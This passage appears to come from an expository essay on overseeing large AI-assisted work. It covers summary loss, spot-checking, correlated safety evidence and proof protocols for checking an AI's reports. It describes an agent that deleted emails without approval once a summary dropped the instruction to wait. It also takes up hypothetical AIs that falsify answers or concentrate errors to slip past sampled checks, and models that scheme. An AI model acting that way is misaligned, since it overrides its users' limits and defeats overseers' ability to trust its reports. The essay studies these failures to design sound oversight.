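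Randomness helps much less with the ambulances. To test whether two lists share an item, the officials need a number of bits proportional to *n*, the number of possible items, even if they use random choices and accept being wrong up to a third of the time. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in 1992, and Razborov gave a simpler proof the same year. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* recommends it as the one result to remember from the field. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* uses a related bound, for proofs that two lists don't overlap, to show that some properties of a network require long certificates.

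A short message is enough to show a conflict because the same message works for many pairs of lists. "Ambulance 9" is good evidence against any two lists that both contain Ambulance 9. Evidence that two lists don't overlap can't be reused so freely, as the earlier proof about a list and its complement shows. If officials accepted the same message for two different pairs, each made up of a list and its complement, they would also accept it for some pair that combines one list from each and shares a vehicle. Each list and its complement therefore need their own message.

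### Which lists are hard to compare

These are worst cases, and they look rather like good plans. In Razborov's, each list contains a quarter of all the items. The lists have nothing in common three times out of four, and otherwise they share exactly one item. By contrast, if each official made a list by tossing a coin for each of 100 vehicles, the chance of no overlap would be (3/4)<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so the officials could report a conflict without exchanging any information. The check requires a lot of communication when the branches have avoided nearly all conflicts but may have missed one.

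Comparing the lists takes less communication when neither list gives any information about the other. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that about √*n* bits are then enough for a small chance of error. For a million possible items, that is on the order of a thousand bits instead of a million. The number of bits needed rises as the lists become more closely related. The city's branches work separately, but they use the same map and the same record of vehicles. Two neighbouring branches may well choose the same ambulance because it is parked between them, so their lists are not independent in the sense the theorem requires.

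Short lists also require little communication. Håstad and Wigderson showed that if each list has *k* items, officials who use randomness need to exchange only about *k* bits, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains. If a district needs 20 vehicles, the number of bits is about the same whether the city owns a thousand vehicles or a million.

A known rule about what the lists may contain can help even when the lists are long. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* has an example that can be applied to the vehicles, though somewhat artificially. Suppose a public chart shows which vehicles have compatible radios. If all the vehicles on District 17's list are compatible with one another, and no two vehicles on District 62's list are compatible, the lists can share at most one vehicle.

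To look for a shared vehicle, the official for District 17 names a vehicle on the district's list that is compatible with fewer than half of the remaining candidates. If District 62 doesn't have it, any shared vehicle must be compatible with it, which rules out at least half of the candidates. If District 17 has no such vehicle, the official for District 62 names one from that district's list that is compatible with at least half of the candidates, and again at least half are ruled out. If neither official can name one, the lists don't overlap. With 1,024 vehicles, this takes about ten rounds and roughly 200 bits. It works only because the officials take turns. If one of them could send only a single message, the number of bits needed would again be proportional to *n*.

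The bound on shared items also applies to one person reading the assembled plan from beginning to end. If the reader pauses halfway, whatever they remember acts as a message from the first half of the plan to the second. To know whether any vehicle appears twice, the reader must therefore remember an amount proportional to the length of the lists. Reading the plan ten times reduces the memory needed by at most a factor of ten, and means reading a million words. Notes are a better solution, but notes that have to work for any lists will be about as long as the lists.

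### The city's four constraints

For the emergency plan, the results come out as follows, if each plan has 20 words about vehicles.

| Constraint | What the checker needs from each plan | Material from 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost under $50 million | One cost | 100 numbers |
| Same evacuation threshold | One river height | 100 numbers |
| No ambulance in two districts at once | The full list of vehicles and times | 2,000 words |
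| Fair treatment | No agreed answer | Up to 100,000 words |

The costs, heights and vehicle lists come to fewer than 3,000 words, even with the names of the districts. The official can read all of this with time to spare, so premise 4 is false for the budget, the threshold and the ambulances, provided that someone has copied out the right entries. The random test for long lists isn't needed for the thresholds, because a river height is already short. For the ambulances, a clerk can sort the entries by vehicle, which puts any double booking on adjacent lines. The official still has more to read as the lists grow. If each plan had 50 words about vehicles, those alone would take up all 5,000 words the official can read.

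Fairness can't yet be checked this way because nobody has said exactly what to compute. Every result in communication complexity starts with a rule that gives a definite answer for any set of facts, and a constraint network needs a list of acceptable combinations. The city could adopt such a rule, for example that the longest wait for a bus may be at most twice the shortest. Fairness would then be almost as easy to check as the budget, since the officials would only have to pass along the longest and shortest waits so far.

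But a two-hour wait is worse in a district that floods within the hour than in one on high ground, and worse for someone who depends on a ventilator. Each correction to the rule requires more facts from the plans, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about which facts are needed. Until they settle on a rule, nobody can tell the official which 95,000 words are safe to skip.

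## Checking summaries of the parts

Large organisations cope with too many documents by having lower-level staff summarise them. The city could do the same by having each branch send up a 50-word report with its 1,000-word plan. The official would then read only the hundred reports, which come to exactly 5,000 words.

A bigger job needs more levels. With 10,000 districts, the reports would run to 500,000 words. Helpers could merge them ten at a time into new 50-word reports, then merge those the same way, leaving 100 reports for the official. No helper reads more than 500 words at a sitting, and each extra level lets the official cover ten times as many districts.

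Checking summaries of the parts can replace a full reading only if the summaries keep whatever would show a fault. For the budget they do, because the checker can use a subtotal in place of the separate costs.

The evacuation thresholds would compress just as well, because a merged report needs only the lowest and highest threshold in its group. But whoever writes the first reports has to know that the thresholds matter. The branch for District 40 has 50 words to cover shelters, routes, staff and cost, so it may write only that residents leave when the river reaches the danger level, and the branch for District 41 may write the same. The two reports then appear to agree, although the danger level is 4 metres in one plan and 4.5 in the other. The exact height looks like a minor detail to anyone who hasn't seen the neighbour's plan, so neither branch was careless to leave it out.

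Knowing what matters is not enough with the ambulances. One list of vehicles takes up a tolerable 20 of the 50 words, but ten lists take up 200, and nobody can safely condense them because any vehicle on them might also be on a list in another part of the city. The report can't include District 8's need for every lane of the north bridge, because the branch for that district never wrote it down.

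Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, proved a theorem about this dependence on later questions. They studied the summaries that AI agents write when their working record outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In their model, a condenser turns the record into a message of limited length, and an interpreter must use only that message to answer a question that arrives later. They proved that the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the message one person would have to send to another who holds the question and cannot reply. The proof is short because the condenser and the interpreter have the same roles as that sender and receiver. Whether a summary is adequate therefore depends on the questions it will be used to answer. A few bits are enough for someone who will ask only about the total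 cost, while someone who might ask about any vehicle needs something close to the full list.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a commercial summariser, Anthropic's compaction service, on a record of 15,000 items. They told it that every later question would be about whether some item was in the record. Its answers were still close to random guessing, and they used a control experiment to trace the errors to information lost in the summary. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact table that programmers have long used for this purpose, made far fewer mistakes. The city should therefore keep its vehicle lists in a table, whatever it does with the rest of the plan.

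### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tried level-by-level summarising on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. It put into practice 2018 proposals by Christiano and Leike, who also co-wrote the paper.

A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, then joined the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and summarised them again, repeating this until one summary remained. Each step also received earlier summaries from the same level, so the steps were not quite branches in the strict sense. To train the model, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two that the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text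 the model had received at that step, which at the upper levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary would therefore pass. All the human feedback came from local checks, which made it affordable. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the data from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

For the final test, two paid readers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were still much worse than the human ones. The ratings for whole books were also well below those for any of the separate steps, because errors from every level end up in the final summary. The local checks alone would therefore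 have made the system look better than it was.

Wu and colleagues reported that the summaries often read like lists of events and lacked coherence. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a request for her hand in marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. They also worried about mysteries, in which an early detail turns out to be important much later, and about love or resentment that builds up through small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary. The city's overspend is also too small to notice in any one part, but a clerk can find it by adding up the costs, which can't be done with hints of resentment.

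They also had a second model answer questions about books and film scripts from the summaries. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct answers, it scored 21.0 using the summaries one level below the top and 18.5 using the final summary. A better score is expected from the lower level because it is longer, but the gap shows that the last merge removed information useful for answering the questions.

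### What newer summarisers lose

A current model can read the whole city plan at once, so the city may not need to merge anything, but the model's summary may still leave out details. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave eight models complete novels and asked for summaries that answered particular questions. They compared the summaries with lists of facts sorted into central themes, supporting points and fine details. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had the most trouble with the fine details, and a river height in the city plan is that kind of detail.

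Merging summaries can also add errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify details the model has made up. They split several summaries of one recent novel, all written by a version of Llama 3.1, into single claims and checked each against the book. With plain merging, 59.1 per cent of the claims were correct, 27.3 per cent contradicted the book, and the rest had no basis in it. When the model also received key sentences from the original at each merge, 72.7 per cent were correct. When it received only those sentences, without the summaries, 48.8 per cent were correct. The exact percentages mean little because they come from a single book, but merging summaries together with extracts also did better on automatic scores for 194 books and 151 sets of court documents.

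A merge can also hide a conflict. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents preparing a software release. One passes on the name of a verified version. Another, working from different information, names a different version. The third combines their messages into a complete and valid set of instructions that omits the verified version. A helper who merges the reports for Districts 40 and 41 could do the same by writing that both evacuate at about 4 metres. The official would then see a consistent plan, although the helper had both figures and could have reported the conflict.

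To measure such losses, Mazumder and colleagues planted a distinctive string of text in one agent's material and tracked it through the team. Agents that merged several inputs dropped the string 1.6 to 5 times as often as agents that passed work along a single line. In many of the failures, one of the inputs contained the string but the merged answer did not. The four models were small or fairly old, and stronger ones probably drop less. But a requirement that only one of ten reports mentions is at risk of being dropped in any merge, and most of the city's implicit choices would be of that kind.

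Summaries seem especially likely to leave out limits on how to do a job. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before a summary replaced its working record. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had kept the goal of tidying the inbox but left out the instruction to wait.

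Across a larger set of tests, the summarisers kept an average of 17 per cent of the instructions that Wang and colleagues had inserted into long records. In records of real programming work that already contained such instructions, no summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98 per cent in one setting and 6.7 per cent in another. Telling a summariser to look for such instructions helped, but on records of ordinary chats it still kept fewer than 40 per cent, while a separate list of the instructions preserved over 90 per cent.

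These summarisers were writing for an agent that had to carry on with a task, and a summary written for an overseer might keep more of the limits. But the city's 50-word reports cut 95 per cent of the text, and according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), agents' summaries typically cut 90 to 99 per cent. The paper also says that two runs may not keep the same things, so even if the report for District 40 keeps its threshold, the report for District 41 may not.

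### Why the writer leaves out what matters

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives the best evidence on why these losses occur. Liu built 56 small text games, each with hidden rules that its designer could state in 300 characters. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

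All six models learned less through the notes. The eighth and last agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half to four lives, depending on the model. Liu then changed one thing at a time. Giving each new agent the complete record of earlier lives removed almost all of the loss, so changing agents was not the cause. Next, Liu kept the 300-character limit but let the writer of each note consult the full record instead of only the previous note and one life. On the games where they had lost most, the two strongest models regained 70 and 82 per cent of the loss. A weaker model regained 40 per cent.

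Most of the damage to the stronger models therefore came from summarising summaries. Liu attributes this to rules that take several lives to work out. Until then, the clues are odd observations, and a writer who doesn't know that they matter leaves them out. The next agent then has nothing to compare a new clue with. Asking the writer for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Allowing longer notes did help, since they have room for observations that nobody yet understands.

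Liu's games are artificial, and the notes formed a chain, whereas the city's reports form a tree. As Liu acknowledges, the size of the loss may be quite different in real work. But the explanation fits the thresholds closely, because a reader needs two plans to see that the figure of 4 metres matters, and each branch sees only one.

Liu recommends writing every summary from the full record. At the prices Tirmazi and colleagues quote for Claude Fable 5, a model could read the city's whole plan and write a 5,000-word report for less than two dollars. Longer records cost more to summarize. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of an agent's history to 100,000 would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. An agent would have to spend that money and time again for every new request, so most agents build each summary on the last one.

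But a model that reads all hundred plans to decide what belongs in the report has done as much reading as a full integration check would require. The official also cannot tell from the report whether the model missed the north bridge.

### Reports that the overseer can open

A common reply is that readers need not rely on a summary alone, because they can use it to find the relevant part of the full text. Wu and colleagues list this among the advantages of their method. If a summary contains an isolated fact, a reader can trace it down through the levels of summary to the original passage.

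Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the idea into its design. Each helper has 15 minutes and cannot take in much material, so messages contain pointers, which are placeholders for text that the helper can open or pass on to someone else unopened. A helper with a question about a book might see its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In the city's version, the report for District 40 would include a pointer labelled "evacuation rule", and opening it would show the 4-metre figure.

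Pointers remove one of the weaknesses Tirmazi and colleagues identified, that the writer has to finish the summary before anyone asks a question. If the official remembers halfway through that all the thresholds should match, they can easily open the same pointer in all hundred reports and compare the short figures. Odd figures in a report also show where to look. An official who sees a total of $56 million can open the largest subtotal, and one who sees a six-hour wait for a bus in District 75 can open that plan to find out why.

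Pointers are much less useful when the official has no question or odd figure to follow up. Suppose the branches cut their reports to 25 words, leaving the official 2,500 words of reading, enough to open two full plans. If only the plans for Districts 40 and 41 conflict, the chance of picking both at random is 1 in 4,950. Pointers to 100-word passages improve the odds slightly. The official can then read 25 of the plan's 1,000 passages, and the chance of opening both conflicting ones is 1 in 1,665. Random inspection can do better against faults that occur in many places. Here the official needs a reason to open those two passages, and two identical sentences about the danger level don't provide one.

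The pointers also have to lead to the right place. Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing which passages to carry along with a summary. Having the model cite its sources worked least well, because it had trouble citing them accurately. Having a program attach each pointer avoids this problem. But neither a pointer nor a citation can lead to something the branch never wrote, such as District 8's need for every lane of the bridge.

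Ought saw that deciding where to look might be too much for any one helper. It worried that failures could go unnoticed when every helper acts sensibly on what they can see but nobody sees the whole. It suggested a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which other helpers can then examine piece by piece. Ought was not sure this would work. Understanding a large body of work through small pieces may be hard for the same reasons that the original task was hard, and helpers who could already do it might not need the command. For the city, this approach would mean splitting the integration check among helpers who each see a few plans, and making all the comparisons that such a split requires.

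### When sound findings add up to a wrong verdict

The district plans cause trouble because they conflict, but reports can also mislead when they agree, like the ten safety papers that all rest on one unproven theory. That example comes from a plan Bowkis and colleagues consider, in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, which they call an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

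Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Some papers may contain mistakes that reviewers miss, and sound papers may share an assumption that nobody has taken into account. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but here the developer may have deployed a dangerous model by then.

Suppose ten studies test a system, and each has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One favourable result is then three times as likely if the system is safe than if it isn't. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, times as likely.

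Now suppose all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false. If it is false, the studies can't tell the difference, and each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is safe. A safe system then produces ten favourable results with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, as before. For an unsafe system, the probability is

0.9 × 0.3<sup>10</sup> + 0.1 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349.

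The results now favour safety by only about 10 to 1. If the overseer began with even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 1 in 11. Treating the studies as independent would have given a chance of 1 in 59,050.

| Favourable studies | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
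| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After about five studies, further ones of the same kind add almost no evidence. The odds in favour of safety can never pass 10 to 1, because an unsafe system has at least a 10 per cent chance of producing the same results as a safe one. Testing the assumption would be a much better use of the time. If that work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the same ten studies would give odds of about 100 to 1.

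An overseer who reads only summaries could easily miss all this. Ten short reports might each state correctly that a study favours safety by about 3 to 1, without showing that these figures depend on each other. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes what a report that gives only a probability cannot convey from the mistakes agents make in choosing and using evidence. The ten reports have the first problem, since even a perfect reader couldn't recover the shared assumption from them. Existing systems for combining agents' reports also seem to handle uncertainty poorly. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes two that rely on "lossy and uncalibrated" summarising, and found none that explicitly models how uncertain the reports are.

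If every report names its assumptions, a written list can show which ones are shared, but only among those that somebody has noticed. Two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a model are easy to connect. Bowkis and colleagues also expect connections that are harder to see. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may have the same blind spots. A group of papers can also be connected even when no two of them are related. For example, if you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, knowing one of those three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Comparing papers two at a time would miss a connection like that, just as comparing districts two at a time missed the crowded school.

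The connections can also change. Suppose several papers set aside the possibility that a model might manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do this, all their conclusions become doubtful at once.

Such connections are why Bowkis and colleagues object to treating recombination as straightforward. They take debate to rely on deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the premises are true and every step is valid. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and no check of the separate estimates shows how strongly they are connected. They point to the Bayesian belief network, a safety engineering tool that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though someone still has to know about a dependence to include it.

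An overseer could instead ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, since a small set is easier to combine. But Bowkis and colleagues note that the overseer then has to trust the agent's choice.

### A proposal to rewrite the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose an idea for future research that they call compactification. Every so often, an agent would write a few new research papers conveying as much as possible of what a large body of work had found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers could score the predictions for accuracy and train the first agent to raise that score. Human reviewers would have far less to read and fewer connected pieces to combine in the final assessment.

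Bowkis and colleagues have not tested the idea. It has a clear advantage over an ordinary summary, because the score penalises the writer for leaving out something the second agent needs. It might also reveal shared assumptions, because if ten conclusions rest on one theory, stating that theory is an efficient way to help a reader predict all ten.

But if the second agent has the same training as the agents that wrote the original papers, it may share their assumption and predict their conclusions accurately even from papers that never mention it. The score also measures agreement with the original research, so if all ten studies are wrong for the same reason, a compactification that repeats their error will score better than one that corrects it.

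The score also depends on which questions are chosen, as we would expect from the theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues. A compactification of the city plan that had to predict each district's evacuation threshold would keep all hundred thresholds, and the official would immediately see that they differ. If the questions covered only each district's main conclusion, such as whether its residents can get out in time, the compactification could omit the thresholds without lowering its score.

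## Spot-checking the assembled work

A summary may leave out the one sentence that would have shown a fault. To avoid that risk, the official can read part of the plan in full. A spot-check is a full inspection of a randomly chosen part of the work, and a simple formula gives its chance of success. If a fraction *f* of the items are faulty and an inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is

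1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a fraction *f* of the items is faulty, the probability that *k* random checks find no fault is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When 1 per cent of the items are faulty, 300 checks find at least one faulty item about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. This is true if the inspector recognises every fault on sight. An inspector who notices only half of them needs about 600 checks for the same result.

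Spot-checks work well for faults that lie within a single district plan. If half the plans relied on a shelter that had closed, reading five would turn up at least one faulty plan 97 per cent of the time.

### Faults that need more than one plan

The official can see a clash between two plans only if both are in the sample. Suppose the official works late and reads ten plans instead of five. The chance that the sample includes District 40 is 10 per cent. The chance that it includes both District 40 and District 41, with their different evacuation thresholds, is

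10/100 × 9/99 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The crowded school is even harder to find, because it shows up only when someone reads the plans for Districts 5, 6 and 7 together. Multiplying by a further 8/98 gives a chance of about 0.07 per cent that the spot-check includes all three.

| Plans read | Chance of including one given plan | Two given plans | Three given plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.006% |
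| 10 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 98 | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The official would have to read 98 of the hundred plans to have a 95 per cent chance of reading both of the plans in a given clash.

An overall plan with many clashes is easier to catch, but less so than one might expect. If every district's plan clashed with exactly one other, there would be 50 clashes, but ten randomly chosen district plans would still contain no clashing pair about 61 per cent of the time.

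The overspend is different because it is spread across the whole city, so checking a few plans is enough to raise suspicion. If district costs typically differ from the average by about $100,000, an estimate from ten random costs will usually fall within about $3 million of the true total of $56 million. Sampling works well for estimating an average, though here the official might as well read all hundred costs.

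### Choosing what to read

The official could sample pairs of plans instead of single plans. The formula then applies with pairs as the items. If 1 per cent of the 4,950 pairs clash, a random sample of 300 pairs will include at least one clash about 95 per cent of the time. But the official would have to read 600,000 words to check them, six times the length of the city plan.

Giving one reader a larger group of plans takes less reading than checking pairs separately, since ten plans contain 45 pairs. In the city where every district clashes with one other, a reader who can keep 23 plans in mind will find a clash 96 per cent of the time. But those plans total 23,000 words, more than four times the official's limit. And if the city plan contains only one clash, the 23 plans have about a 5 per cent chance of including it.

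Checking the riskiest pairs of districts works better than checking plans at random. Disagreements over roads and river levels are most likely to matter between districts that share a side, and if the city lies in ten rows of ten, there are only 180 such pairs. The official can read five plans, and the plans for one district and its four neighbours include four of those pairs. On average, that gives a 2.2 per cent chance of covering a given clash between neighbours, compared with 0.2 per cent for five random plans.

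But targeting only helps against dangers somebody has thought of. If districts 17 and 62 share an ambulance but lie at opposite ends of the city, an official who reads only neighbouring plans will never notice. A predictable choice also creates a bad incentive in training. If the official always reads the plans for the riverside districts, a model can score well while neglecting the rest. It makes sense to draw part of the sample at random, once the plan is final.

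### A low fault rate can hide a fatal fault

Suppose the city plan contains 10,000 separate instructions, and 300 random checks find nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the instructions were faulty, the checks would probably have found at least one, so the official can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But the plan could still contain dozens of faulty instructions.

A clean sample of 300 instructions is good evidence that faults are rare, but almost no evidence that a particular fault is absent. That may be good enough for misspelt street names, but not for an instruction that sends two streams of traffic into each other on a bridge. If exactly one of 10,000 instructions is fatal, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the official would have to read 9,500 instructions to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

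### Procedures that depend on human judgement

Recent work in theoretical computer science describes more exactly when sampling is enough. It concerns oracle-aided computations, which are procedures written out in full except that at certain steps they query an outside source, called an oracle, and use its reply. The procedure has no access to how the oracle arrives at its replies. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use human judgement and the web as examples of oracles. A procedure for checking a long legal contract, for instance, might need a person's verdict on every passage.

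Suppose a program sends a flood engineer 10,000 questions, one for each household in the city, about whether that household could reach its shelter in time, and then applies a fixed rule to the answers. At five minutes a question, the engineer would need more than 800 hours. An AI system can predict the engineer's answers and report the result, and the official would like to check the report with far fewer questions.

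Theorists have known for decades how a weak computer can check a powerful one's long calculation without repeating it. In this method, called an interactive proof, the two computers exchange messages, and a false claim almost always fails one of the weak computer's random tests. But Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results require a full mathematical description of the calculation, and nobody can provide one for an engineer's judgement.

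### When every answer matters

Suppose the plan passes only if the answer for every household is yes. The AI reports that all 10,000 answers are yes, but the engineer would say no for household 6,214. The AI can send the same messages that an honest system would send if every answer were yes. The official can detect the error only by asking the engineer about household 6,214, and the messages give no clue that this is the household to check. If the official asks about 100 households chosen at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that household 6,214 is among them.

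Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no exchange of messages, however clever, can avoid this problem for every oracle-aided computation. Their theorem holds even if the two sides can exchange many rounds of messages and the dishonest side has limited computing power. The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the result depends on every answer being correct, the overseer has to check them all. Chiesa and Liu had already proved several limits of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (2020).

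*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind the 2025 proof. In a simplified picture, a chemist claims that some molecule passes every test in a long series of laboratory tests. A single failed test rules a molecule out. The proof also assumes that the test results are random and independent, so no result gives a clue about any other.

The search for integration faults is often all-or-nothing in the same way. If the official wants to know whether any two district plans clash, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, and a single clash is enough to reject the city plan.

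The limit applies to oracle-aided computations in general, so methods that make further assumptions may avoid it. Chiesa and colleagues list three such assumptions: that one of the two sides in a debate is honest, that the procedure can tolerate some wrong answers, or that the oracle attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer. They develop the third approach, in which the AI proves that it holds a validly signed answer to every question, so the overseer doesn't need to ask any of them again. If the oracle is an engineer, though, the engineer still has to answer and sign all 10,000. This helps an overseer who trusts the engineer, but it does not reduce the total amount of human judgement.

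### Procedures that tolerate some wrong answers

A result is robust if it stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements behind it are wrong. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output.

Suppose the city changes its rule so that the plan passes if at least 90 per cent of households can reach their shelters, but only 80 per cent can. To make the plan pass, an AI now has to falsify at least 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, so a random sample is likely to include some false ones. A sample of 20 questions misses them all about 12 per cent of the time, and a sample of 66 misses them all less than once in a thousand times. At five minutes each, 66 questions take the engineer five and a half hours.

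Sampling alone is enough for a simple percentage, but not if the procedure does something complicated with the answers. A route planner, for example, might ask which roads would stay open, choose routes along them, ask about the bridges on those routes, and then calculate how long the evacuation would take. The official needs to know that both the engineer's answers and the planner's calculations are right. The main protocol from Chen and colleagues checks both.

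1. The AI runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the record and sends it to the overseer. The fingerprint is a short string, and finding a different record that matches it is practically impossible, so the AI can no longer change any entry unnoticed.
3. The AI proves that it holds a record that matches the fingerprint, and that the procedure, given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and reaches the claimed result. A method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 keeps this proof short. It needs no human judgement, because it takes the answers as given.
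4. The overseer picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, and the overseer checks that they match the fingerprint and puts the same questions to the engineer.
5. The overseer accepts the result if all the engineer's answers agree with the record.

If the claimed result is false and the proof in step 3 is sound, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that the sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is less than 13.6 per cent, and a larger sample reduces it further. The number of questions for the engineer depends only on ε and doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

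Chen and colleagues also describe protocols that need no fingerprints and work even against an AI with unlimited computing power. With these protocols, the number of questions for the engineer also grows with the number of stages at which later questions depend on earlier answers, and the overseer's computer must do much more work.

Robustness is also harder to achieve when questions depend on earlier answers. One false answer about a road may send the route planner across a different bridge and change all its later questions. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, only that first answer counts as wrong if the engineer would agree with all the later ones. A robust procedure therefore cannot have an early question whose answer alone determines the result.

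### Whether human judgements are robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They add that many tasks could perhaps be made robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

This argument is convincing for an overall assessment, but less so for a search for one fatal fault. Suppose five engineers compare each of the 4,950 pairs of district plans, giving 24,750 answers, and the majority decides whether a pair clashes. Three false answers about the same pair are enough to hide a clash, so the result can tolerate only two false answers in total. The rule of 2/ε samples then requires checking all 24,750 answers. Redundancy therefore protects the official against engineers who make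 scattered mistakes, but gives little protection against an AI that can concentrate its false answers on one pair.

The overseer may also not know whether a result is robust. Under the 90 per cent rule, an AI has to falsify 1,000 answers if the true figure is 80 per cent, but only ten if it is 89.9 per cent. The official doesn't know the true figure, which is why the AI ran the procedure. A wide margin in the AI's report doesn't show that the result is robust, because the report may be false. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic supervision tasks are robust and how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theory.

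### Rewinding the AI

An overseer who controls the computer running an AI can save the AI's state and restore it later. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability to check robust computations without fingerprints or any other cryptography. They question whether supervision should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI results from October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and a proposed attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those results.

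Their protocol addresses the difficulty of finding one false step in a long record. If one step in a million-step record is wrong, 100 random checks have a 0.01 per cent chance of finding it. The AI therefore uses an error-correcting code to rewrite the record as a longer string. Any two different records become strings that differ in a large share of their positions.

The random test for comparing two copies of the road closures used the same idea. If someone listed the odd-or-even report for every possible selection of positions, two records that differed in a single entry would produce lists that differed in exactly half their places. Such a list would be far too long to use, but Guan and colleagues rely on a code whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

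The check then goes as follows.

1. The AI answers all the procedure's questions, completes the calculation and encodes the record. It keeps the encoded record to itself.
2. The overseer's program saves the AI's state. Each time it wants to read one place in the encoded record, it restores that state and asks for that place alone. The AI has no memory of the other requests, so it can't adjust its replies to fit them, and they have to come from one fixed string.
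3. The program tests all the steps of the calculation together. It gives each step a random weight, and the AI has to show in a short series of exchanges that the weighted errors add up to zero. If every step is right, they do. If even one step is wrong, they almost certainly don't. The program compares the AI's figures with a few places in the encoded record.
4. The program picks about 1.8/ε of the engineer's questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoded record, and asks the engineer.

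A false result gets through a single run at most a third of the time, and five runs reduce this to 1 in 243.

The encoding exposes false calculations but not false judgements. A program can work out that a sum is wrong, so it can combine a million sums into one test that fails if any of them is wrong. This makes one false step in the calculation almost as easy to catch as a thousand. But only the engineer can say whether household 6,214 would be cut off, so one false answer from the engineer still has to be found among 10,000. The protocol therefore needs robustness for the judgements but not for the calculations.

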